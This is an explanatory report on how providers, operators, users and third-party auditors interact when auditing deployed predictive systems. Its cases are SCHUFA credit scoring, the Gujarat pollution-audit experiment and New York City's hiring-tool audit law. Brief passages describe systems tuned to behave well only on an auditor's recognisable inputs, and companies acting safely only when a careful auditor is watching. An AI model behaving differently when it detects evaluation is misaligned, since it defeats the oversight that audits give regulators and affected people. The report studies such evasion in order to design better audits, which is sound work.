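# The roles of model providers, users and third-party auditors in auditing deployed predictive systems

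## Who the parties to an audit are and what each wants, knows and can pay for

A predictive system is software that takes facts about a person and returns a forecast, usually a score or a category. It might estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan, or a patient to develop an infection. The system is deployed once an organisation uses its forecasts in dealing with real people. An audit compares what the system does with what somebody has claimed about it, or with what a law or standard requires. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) follows a recent MIT Press book in defining an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that bear on an AI system, and cautions that an audit produces information that somebody else has to act on. An audit is external when the auditors belong to neither the company that built the system nor the company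 that uses it.

Credit scores are a convenient example because nearly every adult has one. Germany's largest credit bureau, a private company called SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, almost the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. SCHUFA uses the data to predict how reliably each person will pay bills, and people are regularly checked when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract. In 2026 the company was replacing its older scores with a single score from 100 to 999, calculated by adding up points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world.

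### The four parties

SCHUFA builds and supplies the score, so it is the provider. The banks, phone companies and mail-order shops that buy the score and act on it are the operators. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and operator. The user is the person being scored. This is a wider sense of "user" than the everyday one, since the bank chooses SCHUFA and the person cannot switch to a rival bureau. The auditor is an outsider who examines the score.

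| Party | Wants | Knows | Can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the credit bureau) | Continued sales to lenders, a formula that rivals cannot copy, no lawsuits | The formula, the data behind it, and how well it has predicted so far | A full audit, if it expects to gain from one |
| Operator (the bank) | Few defaults, few good customers turned away, no trouble with regulators | The scores of its own applicants, and which of its own borrowers repaid | Tests on its own customers; it can also press the provider for an audit |
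| User (the borrower) | An accurate score, reasons for it, and correction of mistakes | Their own finances and usually their own score, but nobody else's | A few pounds and a copy of their own record |
| Third-party auditor | A fee or grant, a good name, findings worth publishing, sometimes a cause | How to test such systems, but about this one only what others hand over or what it can collect | Very little, until somebody funds the work |

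Most of the difficulty in auditing comes from some parties knowing much more than others. German users have strong formal rights. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a score that largely determines whether someone gets a contract is an automated decision, and vzbv explains that the person may therefore demand a human review and an understandable account of which data counted. Yet when vzbv reviewed cases recorded by its members' advice centres between March and May 2026, it found people whose score had dropped at the changeover although their finances hadn't changed. Some had asked why and received a general description of the method. One consumer who reported more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. The centres record such cases because they are striking, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

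Openness towards individuals can achieve only so much. Someone who adds up twelve lines of points learns how SCHUFA arrived at their score. They cannot learn from their own file whether a recent house move really goes together with missed payments, or whether young people score worse than their repayment record warrants, because answering those questions takes data on thousands of people. They may also be looking at a different score from the one the lender saw. In the United States, lenders buy many scores that consumers cannot, according to *The impact of differences between consumer and creditor purchased credit scores*, a report by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. SCHUFA's new score is meant to end that mismatch, but when SCHUFA published *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, only about a quarter of the companies that had bought its industry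 scores were using the new one. SCHUFA expected around half to be using it by the end of 2026.

The provider knows more than the other parties, but not everything. SCHUFA gets its data from some 9,000 partner firms, and OpenSCHUFA (2018), a project to reverse-engineer the score, complained that SCHUFA accepted no duty to check what those firms sent. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA final report on credit information market study* (2023) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found significant differences between the data held by rival credit bureaus, and that consumers did not know how to see or dispute their records. The bank can compare scores with repayments among the people it lent to, but not among the applicants it refused, some of whom would have repaid.

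### Internal, contracted and independent audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of classifying audits by who performs them. A company performs a first-party audit on its own product. A business partner, or someone the partner hires, performs a second-party audit, typically to check that the terms of a contract are being met. For example, a bank that tested SCHUFA's score before renewing its subscription would be performing a second-party audit. An "ostensibly independent" body performs a third-party audit, usually against pre-existing standards. One of the paper's examples is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

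Facebook engaged that auditor itself, so the label "third-party" guarantees little. Raji and colleagues therefore separately distinguish internal oversight, where the examiner has a job or a contract with the audited company, from external oversight, where there is no such tie. A consultant hired by SCHUFA might call the work a third-party audit, but it might not count as external oversight.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) instead classes audits by employees as first-party, audits by contractors as second-party, and only audits by people with no contractual relationship to the target as third-party. Raji is an author of both papers, so the meaning of "third-party" changed within a single year, partly through the work of the same author. The stricter sense is more useful for asking whom an auditor works for, and companies have an obvious interest in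 the looser one. When pymetrics, a firm that sells screening tests for job applicants, advertised a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had co-written, researchers protested in an open letter. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen describes how her team tried to avoid such disputes by plotting audits on two scales, one for scope and one for independence.

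In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji argues that internal audits tend to protect the customer for whom the company built the system, such as a police department, rather than the people it is used on. The same would hold for credit. When a score wrongly marks down reliable borrowers, the bank loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a flat. An internal team that answers to the bank's wishes will look first at defaults. Raji and colleagues also warn that an external audit may be no different in practice from a first-party audit if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries, including an experiment in which environmental auditors reported more accurately once the firms they inspected no longer paid them.

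Internal auditors have a large advantage in access. Costanza-Chock and co-authors listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in AI auditing, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey, and interviewed leading figures in the field. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit: 12 reported doing internal audits, 16 contracted ones and 11 independent ones, and respondents could choose more than one role. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, but 58 per cent of contractors and 50 per cent of independent auditors did. With groups this small, the difference between 58 and 50 per cent is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between either figure and zero is hard to attribute to chance. One independent auditor, a journalist who scrapes data from websites, named the law as the biggest barrier, because a US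 anti-hacking statute might make it a crime to break a site's terms of use.

Independent auditors were freer to publish their results. Half of them said that they always disclosed their results, while 30 per cent of internal and contracted auditors disclosed theirs half the time or less. Auditors in this sample, most of whom came from the United States, thus faced a trade-off between access and independence. Auditors of every kind lacked the power to make companies act on their findings. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 had no commitment from the audited company to address problems by a deadline. Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made.

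### Principals and agents

In such relationships, economists call the party that delegates work the principal and the party that does it, which may have aims of its own, the agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) summarises the classic literature, in which agents may know more than principals about their own abilities or effort (the problem of hidden information) and principals bear costs in monitoring them. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) describes the case where the principal cannot watch the agent act and sees only an outcome that depends partly on chance. A simple contract that rewards effort is then impossible, because only the agent can tell effort from luck.

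An audit report may list no problems because the system has none or because the auditor was careless, and a reader can't tell which from the report alone.

Banks pay SCHUFA for scores, so SCHUFA works for the banks. If SCHUFA hires an auditor, the auditor works for SCHUFA. Borrowers have the most reason to want errors found, but they hire neither SCHUFA nor the auditor.

### Why users do not simply hire an auditor

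Suppose a flaw in a credit score costs each of 100,000 users £20 a year in more expensive loans, and a competent audit costs £200,000. Together the users lose £2 million a year, ten times the price of the audit, but no single user will spend £200,000 to save £20 a year. If all the users split the bill equally, each would pay £2, and a repair resulting from the audit would save each of them £20 in the first year.

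Counting only one year's savings, a user expects to save £20 times the chance that the provider fixes the flaw, so the £2 is worth paying when that chance is above one in ten. Given how many auditors had seen their recommendations ignored, a cautious user would not count on a fix, but paying can be worthwhile even when one is unlikely.

It tends to fail for another reason, which economists call free riding. If the provider repairs the score, it repairs it for everyone, so a user who kept the £2 saves the same £20 as a user who paid. Each user can see that their own £2 will almost never decide whether the audit goes ahead, and if everyone keeps their money for that reason, the £200,000 is not raised. If one user in twenty pays, the appeal raises £10,000. Those 5,000 people would have to pay £40 each to cover the whole cost, twice what the flaw costs them in a year. At least 10,000 must join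 before the share falls to £20.

Parties cannot opt out of paying a compulsory charge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the companies that build the most advanced AI models, lists industry-wide levies, regulator-administered funds and payment by insurers among the alternatives to fees from the audited company. It also reports that there is little evidence on how well most of these alternatives work.

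People do sometimes pay voluntarily, especially when the sum is small and the cause is popular. In early 2018 two German non-profits, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, asked the public for €50,000 to find out how SCHUFA computes its scores. That is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the nearly 70 million people on whom SCHUFA holds data. The OpenSCHUFA campaign accepted donations of €5 or more and raised the money. It budgeted €22,000 for software that could read photographed credit records and €11,000 for analysis and publication.

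The project found records harder to obtain than money. People sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests for their own data through the project, but the organisers received only about 3,000 of the resulting records, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018). Free riding may be part of the explanation, since donating a record takes effort and gives up some privacy, while the benefit again goes to everyone. Uber drivers, who each have more at stake, have pooled data about their own work. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA gave individuals much less detail than before, and the project could no longer use newly donated records.

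According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of the reports and stressed that the sample was not representative. They found people with rather poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them, and one case in which two versions of the score differed by up to 10 per cent. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that scores favoured older people, women and those who seldom moved house, but the Open Knowledge Foundation admitted that it could not tell how any of these factors entered the formula. This is a respectable result for €50,000 and no cooperation from the provider. It gave politicians something to ask about but fell well short of establishing whether the score was fair.

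### Trusting the auditor that users have hired

Suppose the 100,000 users do raise the £200,000 and hire an auditor. They are now principals and the auditor is their agent, so they face the problem of hidden effort themselves. The auditor could do £50,000 worth of testing, keep the rest, and deliver a report of the same length. It could also soften its findings in the hope of later work from the provider, which is one of the classic conflicts, where an agent and an outsider collude against the principal.

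Someone has to check the auditor's work, which takes skill and time. Each user has only £2 at stake, so hardly any will do it. Free riding therefore makes the auditor hard to supervise, just as it made the audit hard to fund. Users can delegate the checking to a consumer federation, but then they have to trust the federation as well as the auditor.

Publication is the cheapest remedy, because a rival expert can then criticise the method without any user having to pay. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found some support for this when they asked respondents to name the best auditors. Every individual whom several people named had published at least one audit. In principle, 82 per cent of auditors favoured making results or some documentation public. But of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited confidentiality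 agreements with clients.

Another remedy is a principal with more at stake than £2. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests insurers, who have reason to want an accurate auditor because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has an interest only in harms that could lead to claims it must pay. If borrowers cannot sue over paying £20 a year more for credit, the insurer has no reason to look for that extra cost.

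### When a provider would commission an audit unasked

Providers have money and access to their own models, and they initiate some audits. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's owner can reasonably bear the cost of producing the evidence because it gains from a favourable audit. It may need a certificate to deploy the model or sell access to it.

Whether it will do so depends on what it expects the audit to turn up. Let F be the fee, G the gain from a good result, L the loss from a bad one, and p the chance of a bad one as the provider sees it. Commissioning the audit pays when

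(1 − p) × G > F + p × L

A provider will order an audit only if the expected gain from a good result exceeds the fee plus the expected loss from a bad one. If the fee is £200,000, a good result brings in £1 million in new sales, and a bad one costs £3 million in cancelled contracts and lawsuits, the provider will order the audit only if it puts p, the chance of a bad result, below 0.2.

Because providers know more about p than anyone outside, those confident in their systems volunteer for audits, while those with doubts, whose systems most need examining, stay away. Buyers can counteract this by treating the absence of a certificate as a bad sign, so that avoiding an audit also loses sales. A bank, however, will mainly ask whether the score predicts defaults, and may never ask for a certificate on anything else.

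The inequality does not include the £2 million that users lose each year. That loss can affect the provider's decision only through L, if users can sue or embarrass the company, and then it makes the provider less willing to look. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed had encountered this reasoning. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit firm Parity, said that many legal teams believe they have some protection as long as they do not know how much their models discriminate. Legal liability encourages audits only when the company faces the loss whether or not it has looked.

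A provider can also change the terms of an audit to make it worth commissioning. A narrower scope lowers p, and control over publication lowers L. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA for an audit that covered the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments, and required readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such terms make a voluntary audit more likely, but they also make a good result less informative.

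### Access, gaps and errors

How much an auditor can find out depends on how much access the provider gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, for example by submitting an invented applicant's details and reading the score. White-box access adds the internal workings, such as the model's parameters and source code. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat the two as ends of a scale, with access to the raw number behind a prediction and then to the model's internal layers in between. Companies resist giving more access, citing trade secrets and privacy. Some writers include this restriction in their definition of an audit. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes an audit as a way of understanding a system without direct access to its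 internals.

OpenSCHUFA had even less than black-box access. It could see the scores of real people who volunteered them, but it could not submit two invented applicants who differed only in age. So it found that young men often got worse scores but could not determine why.

A common measure for such differences is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, write it as

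d = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0)

where X is a person drawn at random, h(X) = 1 means that the system h makes a favourable prediction, and A marks the group. If a bank's cut-off lets through 70 per cent of applicants over thirty and 60 per cent of younger ones, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues ignore the sign and use the absolute difference. The auditor picks a tolerance, and a system whose gap is larger in either direction fails. The formula takes no account of who would in fact have repaid, so a gap shows that two groups fare differently and leaves open whether the difference is a mistake.

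An auditor works from an audit set, a limited number of cases, and another draw of cases would give a somewhat different gap. That chance variation is sampling error. For two random samples of n₁ and n₀ people with approval rates p₁ and p₀, its typical size, the standard error, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

With 200 people in each group and the rates above, the standard error is about 0.047. The usual 95 per cent range is roughly two standard errors either way, so the true gap could plausibly lie between 0.01 and 0.19. With 5,000 in each group, the range narrows to between 0.08 and 0.12. The formula assumes random samples, but people who volunteer their credit records are not a random sample. Collecting more volunteers reduces the sampling error but not the bias from relying on volunteers.

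Accuracy needs a different measure, the AUC (AUROC in some papers), which is the chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three borrowers who repaid had scores of 700, 650 and 500, and two who defaulted had 600 and 400, the borrower who repaid has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A good overall AUC can hide a poor one for a small group, which is a reason to compute it for each group separately. To compute it, the auditor must know who repaid. The bank knows this for the people it lent to, but nobody knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

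## Who pays the auditor: a randomised experiment in Gujarat

Measuring how often auditors soften their reports to keep a client requires an independent check of what they audited. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 plants, kept the existing arrangement at the rest, and sent separate teams to measure the pollution again.

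The experiment studied pollution audits of industrial plants. It bears on predictive systems because it started from an arrangement in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do when New York City requires audits of their hiring tools. Pollution audits also compare a measurement with a limit, much as an audit of a predictive system can compare a demographic parity gap with a tolerance. The plants were the auditees, and the auditors reported to a state regulator. People living nearby were in the position of the users, since they bore the harm but didn't hire the auditors.

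### The old arrangement

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and sent a yearly report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Because the court had foreseen the conflict of interest, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

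These safeguards did little, because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, some auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers before the experiment that the system produced unreliable information.

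### What the experiment changed

The trial covered the audit years 2009 and 2010 in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities.

| | Old arrangement (240 plants) | New arrangement (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant | Random assignment by the researchers |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
| Size of the fee | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
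| Repeat measurements | None until a survey late in the second year | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but not where it would happen. In the first year, there was no stated consequence if an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements poorly. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how much their readings differed from the repeat measurements. They paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

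Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The auditors were not warned, and the measurements did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both arrangements.

### What the repeat measurements showed

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in the smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the repeat measurements found only 19 per cent in that range.

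Honest readings can cluster just under a limit if plants save money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass. But the repeat measurements would then have clustered there too, and they did not. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new arrangement still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with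 14 per cent in the repeat measurements. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either arrangement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall came from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure also partly reflected a few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

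The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were those far above the limits. The Board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Most of the AI auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed had no regulator likely to act on their reports.

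### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They judged the sample of 473 plants too small to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If nobody checks the audits, an auditor can keep a higher fee and invent the figures as before. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even with some checking. If the regulator assigns auditors but sets the fee too low, they cannot afford to take samples.

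The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no comparable jump elsewhere. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that January may have caused the jump. The experiment does not prove that auditees should not pay auditors, since it changed the choice of auditor, the fee and the checking as well as the payer.

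### The auditor's choice as an inequality

Suppose an auditor has found a plant over the limit and is deciding whether to say so. Let q be the chance of a repeat check, P the penalty if the check exposes a false report, B the bonus the auditor would then lose, and V the future business that an adverse report would cost. Reporting truthfully pays when

q × (P + B) > V

Under the old arrangement, q was close to zero, and so was the left-hand side. If the plant brings the auditor 15,000 rupees of profit a year and could renew for two more years, V is 30,000 rupees, and the auditor does better by lying.

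If there is a one-in-five chance of a repeat check but the plant still chooses its auditor, P and B together must exceed 150,000 rupees. The bonus scheme put at most 17,500 rupees per audit at stake, so the penalty would have to exceed 132,500 rupees, more than five times the average price of an audit. Random assignment reduces V to about zero because the plant can neither rehire nor dismiss the auditor. An expected loss of 0.2 × 17,500 = 3,500 rupees is then enough to satisfy the inequality.

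That is too optimistic, because the inequality leaves out the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory analysis cost about 26,000 rupees per audit, so an auditor with ten plants who invents every reading saves 260,000. If each plant independently has a one in five chance of being checked, the chance that at least one of the ten is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Dropping from the highest pay band to the lowest costs 175,000 rupees over ten audits, so the expected loss is about 156,000. That is less than the saving, so the bonus alone would not make honest work pay. The auditor would also have to expect exposure to cost about 116,000 rupees in future work. This fits the researchers' suggestion that auditors feared exclusion from the scheme or the loss of their certificates, although the experiment threatened neither.

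### Collusion between the auditor and the auditee

A plant that can't choose its auditor can still offer a bribe. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published 1986) models this problem with a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who in Gujarat would be the regulator, the auditor and the plant. The supervisor sees evidence about the agent's effort that the principal cannot see, and reports on it.

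As long as the supervisor and agent cannot secretly pay each other, the principal can simply pay the supervisor a fixed wage whatever the report says. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can reward or punish the agent based on the report.

Secret payments undo this. In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces on behalf of an employer who sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the worker earns less for each reported fault, worker and engineer can do better by reporting none and sharing the gain. An employer who foresees this learns nothing from the reports and has no reason to hire the engineer. The result is less extreme when the employer can observe something else that is correlated with the truth and tie the engineer's pay to it. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements served this purpose, and the fixed fee would not have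 been enough without them.

Tirole points out that the secret payment is seldom cash, because cash would be evidence of the deal. Defence contractors, for instance, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. No court will enforce such a bargain, so the parties rely on seeing each other again. Tirole therefore sees an advantage in short relationships and outside examiners. But Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor must first learn a client's books. Learning how a complicated predictive model works could take just as long.

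A plant and its auditor may also collude before the auditor has any findings to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor. They show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring costs little and is likely to yield information. In Gujarat, the fieldwork and laboratory tests cost more than the average plant paid for the whole audit, and some auditors evidently did not monitor the plants.

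### How far the result applies to predictive systems

The scheme depended on repeat measurements, which are harder to arrange for a predictive system. A chimney's emissions vary from day to day, but the chimney is the same ten days later, whereas a provider may have retrained its model in that time. If a second test then finds a different parity gap, the regulator can't tell whether the first auditor lied or the system changed. The provider would have to keep a dated copy of every version, and the regulator would need a way to confirm that the copy was the version in use. Repeat tests could then be easier for software than for chimneys, because the same version of a scoring model normally gives the same score for the same inputs.

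Another difference is that the particulate limit was a fixed number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, with a standard way of measuring it. Two honest auditors of a credit score might disagree because they chose different fairness measures or audit sets. A regulator that wanted to pay auditors for accuracy would first have to specify the measure and the audit set.

Even in Gujarat, a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the audit, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. A model provider that recognised an auditor's inputs could similarly make its system behave well on those inputs, with almost no effort.

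### Paying AI auditors for vigilance

A regulator can reward accuracy only if it can measure it. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) ask how a government should pay auditors of advanced AI when it cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones. In their model, 50 AI companies compete to bring a new capability to market and can move faster by neglecting safety. Careful auditors catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and careless ones never do, but careful auditing costs 1 unit more. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how to behave. Over time, both auditors and companies copy the behaviour that has earned the most.

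If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, careful auditors earn nothing from companies that behave well only in front of them, and they still lose the 1 unit that careful auditing costs. Auditors then become careless, and companies go back to being unsafe. The model's alternative is a "vigilant" incentive, in which the government pays every auditor an amount g per company and takes it back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. With the same companies, a careful auditor ends up with g − 1 and a careless one with nothing, so a careful auditor earns more when g is above 1. The scheme fails if a fifth of the money goes on bounties instead.

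Gujarat's bonus already avoided the trap, since it rewarded readings that matched the repeat measurement whether the plant was clean or dirty.

The threshold of 1 assumes that the government discovers every miss. Suppose it discovers only a share c of them. A careless auditor then keeps the payment with probability 1 − c, and being careful pays only when g − 1 > (1 − c) × g, which simplifies to

c × g > 1

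If the government found one miss in five, matching the rate of repeat checks in Gujarat, g would have to exceed 5. This is the earlier inequality with the cost of careful work in place of the lost business.

Bova et al. also assume that companies can judge an auditor's quality in advance, and they leave out collusion, which they acknowledge could outweigh any incentive the government offers. The benefit is smaller with about ten AI companies than with 50. The model is a good argument against bounties, but its support for the alternative is tentative for now because nobody has tried the scheme on real AI auditors.

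### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of what the researchers had tested. According to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped fund the study, the Board approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced a revised scheme in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software assigns the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits whom. Plants once again pay for the audits, but the price is fixed and they don't choose the auditor, which keeps V low. EU law also makes the largest online platforms pay for their audits, but it lets them choose the auditor, subject to rules on independence.

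Both organisations have an interest in presenting the reform as a success. They document its adoption, but neither offers a new comparison of audit reports with repeat measurements, so it remains unclear whether false reporting stayed low. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

India's national government has since adopted random assignment in its 2025 rules, which also create a class of registered environmental auditors and an agency to certify and oversee them, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that unclear lines of authority and poor transparency could still undermine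 the auditors' credibility.

Gujarat's old system may have been so poor that almost any reform would have improved it, and auditors with a reputation to protect may behave better. Even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat higher prices. But evidence from credit ratings, which predict whether a borrower will default, suggests that reputation is not enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This is what the inequality predicts when V is large, although companies that bring an agency more business may also differ in other ways.

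## Hiring tools in New York City: employers choose and pay their auditors

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to hire an auditor for software that helps them decide whom to recruit or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The company that sells the software is the provider, the employer is the operator, and job applicants are the users. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old arrangement, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's calculations.

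### What the law requires

An employer first has to work out whether the law covers its software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide to the law, a tool is covered if it uses statistics or AI to make predictions or classifications about candidates and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. A tool meets the second condition if it is the only factor in a decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules a decision reached in another way. At its *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, the Department gave the example of recruiters who pick ten applicants for interview and then use software that removes the ones it rates a poor fit. The law does not cover software that only searches a bank of résumés for people to approach.

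Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties. The law covers an employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and two human reviewers 30 per cent each, but not one that gives the score 30 per cent, one reviewer 40 per cent and the other 30 per cent.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that each employer makes this judgement itself and that applicants have no formal way to challenge it. They also read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words, as industry had asked.

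An employer that the law covers may use the tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year. The audit must compare how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women, but it need not cover age or disability. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results.

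Applicants who live in the city must also receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice names the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explains how to ask for an accommodation under other laws. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but Wright and colleagues explain that the employer need not offer another kind of assessment unless a different law, such as one on disability, requires it.

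Gibson Dunn (2023), another law firm, reports fines of $375 to $1,500 per violation. Fines can accrue daily, so one violation that lasts a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

Under Local Law 144, no audit result counts as a fail, so an employer whose audit shows a large disparity can keep using the tool, provided it publishes the figures. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but other agencies enforce them.

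### Who pays the auditor and who supplies the data

The law requires an "independent" auditor. The city's guide excludes anyone who works for the employer or the provider, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The employer may still pay the auditor for the audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use a stricter classification, under which such an auditor is a contracted, second-party auditor. The Department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A provider may also commission an audit of its own tool and share the results with customers, but each employer remains responsible for complying with the law.

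The audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool has treated real candidates. Employers with too few records can use data from other employers or artificial test data. Any employer may also limit the records to one region or period if the published summary explains why. The rules are much vaguer about the auditor's work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) finds that the rules largely leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

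In practice, auditors have to negotiate for data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, and several described the provider as the main obstacle. The provider often holds the records, but the law binds only the employer, since the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. One auditor had to be "aggressive" with a provider to get the data, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and providers had hindered them.

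The interviews also showed how much an audit's result can depend on which records the auditor sees. One interviewee said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do so. Some clients handed over little data until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access. The rules forbid auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees reported that auditors often inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

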